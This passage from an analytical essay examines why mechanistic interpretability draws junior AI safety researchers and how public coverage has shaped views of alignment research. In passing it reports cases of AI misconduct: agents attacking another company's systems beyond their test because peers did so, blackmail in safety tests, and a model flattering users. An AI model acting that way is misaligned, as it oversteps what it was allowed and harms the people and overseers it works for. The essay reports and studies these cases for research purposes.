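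The 2026 MATS analysis suggests that mathematicians were also more likely to be chosen for interpretability. Among applicants to interpretability streams, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly three times the odds of being ranked by a mentor, after controlling for other scores. Software engineering skill made almost no difference. In control and oversight, the same increase in the software score was associated with about 1.6 times the odds. The interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people, so these estimates are rough, and they describe the mentors' choices, not the applicants' reasons. Still, for someone asking which area of AI safety would value a mathematics degree, the analysis points to interpretability, the same answer Charbel-Raphaël got.

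### Training for a different job

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was confident that a significant fraction of young alignment researchers chose mechanistic interpretability partly for career capital, because it would also qualify them as ordinary machine learning engineers. He also made the stronger claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were willing to support MATS streams, internships and junior posts in interpretability partly because they expected some of those people to move into work on making AI more capable.

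Another commenter thought the claim about newcomers was plausible but doubted the one about the labs. This person didn't believe that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's MATS stream to find staff for other teams, and was certain it didn't fund the stream directly for that reason, but found Anthropic's junior hiring a more plausible case. Habryka conceded that Nanda had unusual freedom, but thought Google DeepMind would be less happy about employees spending time on mentoring if the research impressed machine learning specialists less. Habryka and the commenter also had different impressions of how much freedom Google DeepMind's staff had in general.

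Neither side produced hiring records, but the available evidence doesn't favour the stronger claim, that labs were using interpretability mainly to train engineers for other teams. In spring 2024, only 3.7 per cent of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they were working on AI capabilities, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* discussion. One of those had joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety work as soon as possible. Alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to reply, and people with safety jobs at a lab can still do commercially useful work. Even so, if the claim were true, more of those engineers should have appeared in the survey.

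People also disagree about whether interpretability teaches the right skills. One researcher wrote that it had taught them to avoid fooling themselves and to get to a first result fast, but little about training language models, evaluating them, or writing code that runs well at large scale. A lab would want an engineer who can do those last three things. This is one person's experience, and newcomers could still believe interpretability will help them get such a job even if it teaches them less than they expect.

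Causation may also run the other way. As someone pointed out to Habryka, people who already enjoy machine learning engineering may choose interpretability because it suits them. In 2026 Anthropic tried to recruit experienced infrastructure engineers into interpretability, the opposite of the move Habryka had described.

Career benefits matter to MATS trainees in general. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé. Answering was voluntary, and *MATS fellow selection* warns that the survey over-represents successful and engaged alumni. The survey also covers every research area, so a stronger résumé can't explain why somebody chose interpretability over evaluations.

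### The attraction of the labs

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 trainees which organisations they wanted to meet at a career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. A commenter named Akash, who worked in AI policy, thought many trainees would do more good elsewhere, for instance at government AI safety institutes. He suspected that people who enjoy the kind of research done at labs want to work there, but also that wanting a lab job leads people to choose that research.

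Nanda, who said that his job at Google DeepMind biased him, thought the preference was reasonable. Since 44 per cent of the trainees' research was on interpretability, it made sense for many of them to want jobs at companies with interpretability teams, and he could name few alternatives besides the research organisation Apollo and some university groups. If so, the survey is weak evidence about prestige, because a trainee could have become interested in interpretability first and ranked Anthropic first only because it had the most jobs in the subject.

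Kidd acknowledged that money and status probably motivated some trainees, but he thought nearly all cared about reducing the risks of AI. Mentors had rated the median trainee 8 out of 10 for commitment to that goal, and 85 per cent of trainees at 6 or above. A score of 5 meant the trainee was partly motivated by the goal but might switch to something else if pursuing it became too inconvenient.

One critic replied that many mentors worked at the labs themselves and so were poor judges of whether a trainee's wish to do the same was a bad sign. MATS then split the ratings by type of mentor. Lab mentors gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78 per cent of their trainees at 6 or above, while other mentors averaged 8.0 and rated 90 per cent that highly. Of the trainees rated 5 or lower, 63 per cent had a lab mentor, compared with 27 per cent of the rest.

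This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how lab prestige affects the mix of recruits. Lab mentors may rate trainees more strictly, or they may attract more people who are there for the job. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely, while MATS suggested that both were probably true. Having the same mentors rate both groups of trainees would have helped to settle the question. The ratings aren't separated by research area, so they don't show whether interpretability trainees were less committed than others.

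Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because the researchers whom newcomers might copy also tend to work on tractable projects at employers that pay well. Someone with access to the applications for Nanda's MATS stream could test it by counting sparse autoencoder projects before and after he and his team publicly made that work a lower priority in 2025. If beginners copy prominent researchers, those projects should have become less common.

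### A honeypot for junior researchers

Charbel-Raphaël taught interpretability in his own classes because it was an engaging introduction to AI research. He compared it to a honeypot because it was very good at attracting technical people, but he thought most of them would then do more good in another area, unless they were exceptionally suited to interpretability.

His main reason was that other methods usually do the same job more directly. He expected that if a lab announced it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would have played a large part in the discovery. He also thought too few people worked in other areas, such as developing tests for dangerous capabilities, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and working out the technical details of AI regulation. On this last area, he cited careers advice by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought a complete beginner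 could plausibly contribute something new within six months.

The competition also discouraged people who worked hard to get into the interpretability streams at MATS and were turned down. Charbel-Raphaël called their loss of motivation an important recent problem. He suspected, too, that Distill had fascinated many people who went on to make AI more capable. If so, good publicity for interpretability may have drawn people into the work he wanted to slow down.

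Ngo strongly disagreed with him about how to judge research, arguing that big discoveries open up possibilities nobody could have imagined beforehand. No one could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo couldn't have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought alignment researchers too often worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, when they should also follow whatever research was teaching them something. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought this was reason enough to recommend it.

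That is a good answer to the demand that researchers explain in advance how every interpretability project will prevent a disaster. It is weaker against the complaint about how many people work on interpretability, because unpredictability is a reason to spread people over many kinds of research. Going by Charbel-Raphaël's figures, Ngo conceded that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Although he disagreed with Charbel-Raphaël about the value of the field, they largely agreed about the ARENA class.

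Others in the discussion disagreed about how much understanding would be enough. One thought that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters might run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A Google DeepMind researcher more modestly wanted to create new tools that other safety methods could use, for example by showing what a model is thinking about while it argues a case. A few dozen extra beginners would make little difference if interpretability had to succeed so ambitiously, but any one of them might build something useful under the more modest aim.

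Charbel-Raphaël's prediction about deception has held up only partly. Anthropic's alignment tests exposed bad behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when researchers steered its activations. But the steering was simple, so the example is better evidence for looking inside models than for training many people in dictionary learning.

Whether the honeypot does harm depends largely on what its recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose that interpretability attracts $n$ people, that each does an amount of good $v$ there, and that a fraction $s$ of them would otherwise have worked in another area of alignment and done an amount of good $w$. If the rest would have done nothing for alignment, the net benefit is

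$$n(v - s w)$$

This is positive whenever $v/w$ is greater than $s$. For example, if an interpretability researcher does half as much good as somebody in another area, recruitment is worthwhile as long as fewer than half the recruits would otherwise have gone into that area. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the formula leaves out people who become discouraged or end up making AI more capable. But Charbel-Raphaël could be right that most recruits would do more good elsewhere even if the field gained from attracting them.

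It would gain more if some of those recruits then moved, as he had hoped. One person who was thinking of doing more interpretability read his post to see whether it would change their mind. It mostly didn't, because they took the poor quality of existing work as a reason to do better work. People seem more flexible when they apply for a place. In summer 2026, only 40 of the 108 people who accepted offers from MATS joined the stream they had ranked first.

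## What the public results taught people about alignment research

Someone who knew alignment research only from Golden Gate Claude, the tracing of Claude's rhymes and the J-space would probably think it was the science of looking inside models. They would know that nobody fully understands how language models work, that AI companies employ people to find out, and that the answers might make AI safer. They would know much less about how developers train models to behave well, test them or supervise them.

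### From "much more control" to a microscope

In May 2024, journalists presented Anthropic's features as a possible way to control AI. A photo caption in The Star's *AI’s black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), a Malaysian newspaper's reprint of the *New York Times* article, described the findings as "possibly helping to prevent their misuse". GZERO Media wrote that there was hope AI companies would soon have "much more control over their creations". When Anthropic released its circuit papers the following March, Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed a "fundamental breakthrough" and wrote that the work might help make models "safer, more secure, and more reliable".

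None of these phrases explains how a list of features, or a diagram of how Claude finds a rhyme, would prevent misuse. A reader could easily suppose that understanding a model is nearly the same as controlling it. Templeton and colleagues had written that they hadn't shown any feature to be useful for safety. The journalists were therefore reporting a hope, although they used words such as "possibly" and "may".

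In February 2026, the New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* described interpretability as a new science of how language models work and what they are, with Anthropic as its "nerve center". Coverage of the J-space that July was mostly about consciousness. Readers of these articles might have thought interpretability was a kind of psychology, with safety as one of its uses.

In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described alignment and interpretability as separate activities. It said that researchers use "alignment" to mean giving a model a task and watching what it does, while interpretability researchers look at the wiring. This corrects the idea that alignment research consists of looking inside models, but it seems to reduce alignment to behavioural testing and leaves out training. Axios also quoted Google DeepMind's description of its interpretability tools as "a microscope".

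Axios gave a more specific reason than the earlier articles for why interpretability might be needed. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Across these few articles, the case for interpretability shifted from a general hope of control to helping with audits that behavioural tests might soon be unable to handle alone. Nobody appears to have checked whether the rest of the coverage changed in the same way.

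### What the labs and conferences publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and put each in a single category.

| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
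| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| All other approaches | 11 | 14% |

Most of the research in the largest category is about how to train models on people's judgements of their answers, and what to do when the answers become too difficult for people to judge. Interpretability came second, so journalists were right to treat it as a major part of the labs' safety research. But most of the interpretability work came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 interpretability papers to the company, which leaves at most seven for the other two labs together.

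Published papers give a distorted picture of alignment research because labs have reasons to keep some of it private. A lab can publish most interpretability research without much risk, but research on defending models may help attackers, and research that makes models more useful as well as safer may help competitors.

Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to do little for a lab's reputation with customers in the near future, but thought technical people would understand impressive results, which would help with hiring. They inferred this from the companies' incentives and had no data on applicants. If they were right, a lab has a reason to publicise interpretability research even when the research's value for safety is uncertain.

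Counts that include other organisations also show interpretability as a large part of the field, though not most of it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Of these, 2,182 were mainly about the safety of highly capable AI systems. Interpretability accounted for 34.9 per cent of them, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) for 19.3 per cent and alignment training for 18.2 per cent. Silva counted general insights into how models represent information as safety research, even in toy models, so some of the interpretability papers may come from people with no interest in alignment. The count also leaves out work that labs published only on their own websites, such as Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

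Silva found that the share of safety papers devoted to interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9 per cent in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 34 papers. The number of interpretability papers rose from about 19 to more than 400 over the same period, but research on attacking and constraining language models grew faster. If the public results had led researchers to equate alignment with interpretability, interpretability's share would probably have risen. The share might have fallen further without the publicity, but these figures give no sign that interpretability was crowding out other safety research.

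Interpretability was already popular by 2020. *AI safety* (2020), a count of published papers, identifies interpretability, together with the older field of explainable AI, as the most important source of growth in technical safety research.

### Fifty posts and thirty-five posts

On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's research page listed 50 posts under alignment and 35 under interpretability. These counts don't measure how the company divides its effort.

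Counting the posts on the page gives a few preliminary experiments the same weight as a project that took a large group many months. Anthropic (2024) told readers to treat one collection of the interpretability team's notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". That collection has one entry on the page, and so does the very large J-space paper.

The interpretability team also publishes the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and the alignment team publishes Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which mixes research with at least one recruitment notice, for a fellowship. One project on the alignment team's blog trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, which is interpretability research by most definitions.

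Some papers belong to both teams. They collaborated on one about giving a model a hidden objective and asking researchers to find it, according to a summary listed among the posts of Jermyn, an AI safety researcher. If such a paper is listed under only one team, the other team's total will be too low. The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to research. What seems to be a slightly earlier copy of the page lists 51 alignment posts and fewer posts on economics, engineering and science, so Anthropic apparently later removed an alignment post or moved it to another category.

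The number of posts is an even worse guide to the number of staff. The people who train a commercial model to behave well may publish little because their work goes into the product. They far outnumber any interpretability team, according to the rough count in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*.

On the page, Anthropic describes the alignment team's work as training, evaluation and oversight, and lists interpretability as a separate team. Many researchers consider interpretability part of alignment research, so a newcomer could reasonably be confused about whether someone who traces circuits is working on alignment.

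### The case for a concrete story

Supporters think the public results gave outsiders a concrete account of the alignment problem and of progress in solving it. In a 2023 discussion, one supporter argued that interpretability provides a non-technical story about how big the problem is and how people might solve it, and that no other approach did this nearly as well.

This argument assumes that people need such a story. They probably did in 2024, when much of the worry about misaligned AI concerned systems that didn't exist yet. By September 2026 there were other concrete stories. Axios explained misalignment using an incident from that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face instead of completing the test they had been given. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its peers were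 doing it. Readers could understand what had gone wrong without hearing about features or activations.

The argument also assumes the story is accurate. The models are poorly understood, but *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) objects to how the industry and the press use this mystery. Its example is a blackmail test on Claude Opus 4, much like the one Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5. Salvaggio thought the model would inevitably threaten blackmail after such a prompt, and that journalists had overdramatized the result.

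"Inevitably" is too strong, since Sonnet 4.5 made no threats until researchers interfered with its activations. But Salvaggio had a point, because a reader who hears that a model is a black box and that it resorted to blackmail may not realise how carefully someone had arranged the situation.

Progress in understanding models also has to count as progress in making them safe. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) give a philosophical reason to think it does. They argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, which explainable AI usually misses because it breaks the problem into pieces. They argue that researchers should look for mechanisms instead. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) goes further and describes alignment without interpretability as "a matter of hope", but it also calls for behavioural methods. Golden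 Gate Claude shows only that researchers can find and change a feature.

Finally, people who become interested in interpretability have to care about alignment more generally, or at least do work that helps with it, and those who come only for the puzzles may do neither.

### False control and safety washing

People often object that interpretability makes people feel they control a model when they don't. Charbel-Raphaël recalled spending five hours on the mechanisms in one well-known paper and then overestimating how much he understood. A member of the public who watches Anthropic turn a concept up and down has even less reason to notice what is missing.

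Anthropic's own research supports this objection. In experiments on steering and social bias, Anthropic found that features apparently related to gender bias could also have a large effect on age bias, so the text that activated a feature didn't always predict what changing the feature would do. More encouragingly, steering with a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of social bias without much apparent harm to the model's abilities.

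Even perfect knowledge of a model's intentions might not be enough to ensure safety. In *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, a software engineer and self-described "concerned layman" argues that interpretability might catch a model secretly planning to seize power, but not one that openly persuaded people to give it more power. Developers might also keep rejecting models with faults they could detect until only models with undetectable faults remained.

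The usual reply is that researchers publish these limitations themselves, as Anthropic did with its steering results. That answers the charge that they hide problems, but it is less useful to people who have only seen the bridge demo, since few of them will read a later study of its side effects. But behavioural tests can create the same false sense of control when a model passes all of them.

Critics also accuse labs of safety washing. Charbel-Raphaël wrote that some safety research at the big labs served to make their work on more powerful models look legitimate, and a year later Stephen Casper accused Anthropic of safety washing. The software engineer wondered whether Amodei's essay was also safety washing.

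*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, and found that company research was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as misinformation, persuasion or medical use, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues complained that Anthropic was promoting interpretability and documenting the use of Claude for recruitment fraud and malware without proportionately increasing its research on safeguards for models already in use.

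Companies and universities differ little in this neglect, which suggests that a wish to look responsible is not the main reason for it, because university researchers have no model to sell. Delaney and colleagues' analysis also counts somewhat against the charge, because it found that other labs published less interpretability research than Anthropic. They should have published as much if it were mainly an easy way to improve a company's image. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain the difference. Anthropic's team has since moved towards investigating real incidents, which is closer to what Strauss and colleagues wanted.

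Safety washing doesn't require bad motives, since Anthropic's researchers can be sincere while the company benefits from their reputation. If Delaney and colleagues are right, the people most likely to be impressed are technical people considering a job there. They could ask whether an interpretability result has ever changed what the company did. Anthropic has used interpretability methods to audit models before release, but it doesn't appear to have said that a result stopped a release.

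### Build first, align later

Charbel-Raphaël's main complaint was that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. He thought it was better to prevent the danger than to fix it afterwards. The public results fit the idea he objected to, because each starts with a finished model and shows researchers trying to work out what it is doing. Someone who learned about alignment this way might never consider whether the company should have built the model.

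Remmelt, who has argued against mechanistic interpretability as a way to make AI safe, described a researcher who thought aligned AI was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine and wanted development to stop. People in the field usually told him that commercial pressure was too strong for that to happen, and that the best anyone could do was work for a small chance of success. If they are right about the pressure, it makes sense to study the models companies will build anyway. But their reply assumes what Charbel-Raphaël wanted people to question, and it may become self-fulfilling if everyone worried about AI accepts it.

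Interpretability doesn't depend on that assumption. Not knowing what a model is doing is a reason to delay building a stronger one, and Amodei himself called such ignorance basically unacceptable. The software engineer suggested that interpretability would be more useful during a pause, because people could learn to get more out of existing models. The publicity favours building first mainly because companies already building models produce most of it, and their job advertisements offer readers a way to help with the models but not to stop them.

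### What is easy to show

Another objection is that striking results draw attention away from less visible work. Charbel-Raphaël thought people held interpretability to a lower standard than other research. In 2023, researchers found a way to generate attacks that worked on several leading chatbots, without explaining the models' internals. He suspected safety researchers would have been wildly excited if the same result had come from interpretability.

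Silva's count gives some support to the objection. Papers on controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk made up only 1.3 per cent of the total, or 28 papers in six years. These subjects are harder to turn into a demo the public can enjoy. But Silva excluded industry reports, where labs publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and red-teaming was the second-largest subject in the count. It isn't clear that interpretability took researchers away from any of these subjects.

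Silva was more concerned that only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities, while 94 per cent relied on automated measurements. The paper acknowledges that this is partly because Silva's definitions assigned most research on bias to AI ethics instead of safety. Still, the figures suggest that safety researchers in general prefer to study what they can measure on a model. Interpretability researchers share this preference with red-teamers and most others in technical safety, so a reader who studied a benchmark instead of Golden Gate Claude would overlook much the same harms.

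### "The Misguided Quest"

In May 2025, about three weeks after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott published the best-known attack on mechanistic interpretability as a priority, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that the field had produced almost nothing useful despite more than a decade of work and millions of dollars.

Hendrycks and Hiscott began by arguing that AI models are so complex that researchers should start from higher-level patterns, just as meteorologists don't follow every molecule and psychologists don't trace every neuron. They doubted that anyone could compress a model of several terabytes into a paragraph, which would mean shrinking it by a factor of more than a billion. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

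They then listed methods that had once seemed promising. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers took months to find the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders had just performed worse than a simple baseline.

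Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in the newsletter version of their essay that Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability. The same sentence on the AI Frontiers website refers only to sparse autoencoders, which matches what the team announced that March. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought that a leading lab was giving up on the field.

Their alternative was representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. Researchers using it study patterns of activity across many neurons and change them directly. The two approaches are more similar than the essay suggests. Features are already patterns across many neurons, and steering a model with a feature is much like steering it with one of Hendrycks's representations. A reader of the newsletter made a similar point using an unreviewed experiment on a small model. Thirteen of the 15 features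 the reader studied had almost no effect on their own, but some groups of features had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

That August, Potts (2025) answered several of the same criticisms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He pointed out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and so should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also gave examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of examining an image classifier to design one of the best classifiers of its time.

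Potts's comparison with biology is persuasive about access, but it doesn't show that the explanation will be short enough to use. Whether it will be depends largely on what people want it for. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but an auditor may only need to know whether a model recognised a test or hid a goal. Their warning about unusual cases still applies, because a partial explanation may not cover the situation that matters.

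Potts largely agreed with the critics about safety and wrote that he still had no success story. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

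Some later results, such as Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, have weakened the claim that the returns from interpretability research are "roughly nonexistent". But the simple steering that worked in those tests is the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred.

Both papers also bear on recruitment. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought mechanistic interpretability attracted people who like tidy, mathematical explanations, whether or not it was likely to work. They also thought the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and related funders had brought it too much attention. Potts wanted to recruit more of his "smartest colleagues", and one of his suggestions was to "diversify away from AI safety". He evidently thought interpretability's close association with safety, which the labs' public results had done much to promote, was putting off some good scientists.

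### Surveys nobody has run

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be a good thing, but they cited no survey. The polls that Delaney and colleagues mention found that most people were worried about AI and supported safety efforts, but the pollsters didn't ask which kind. There doesn't seem to be a published survey in which either the public or AI researchers rank interpretability against other approaches to safety. Publication counts can't replace such a survey, because people may work on one approach while thinking another is more important.

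What readers learned from the coverage is also unknown. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by giving some people an article about Golden Gate Claude and others an article about a behavioural test, then asking both groups what alignment researchers do and how close they are to making AI safe. If the first group more often described alignment as looking inside models, the article probably taught them that. To learn whether the idea lasts long enough to affect a career, a programme such as MATS could ask on its application form what alignment researchers do and where the applicant first heard of alignment.
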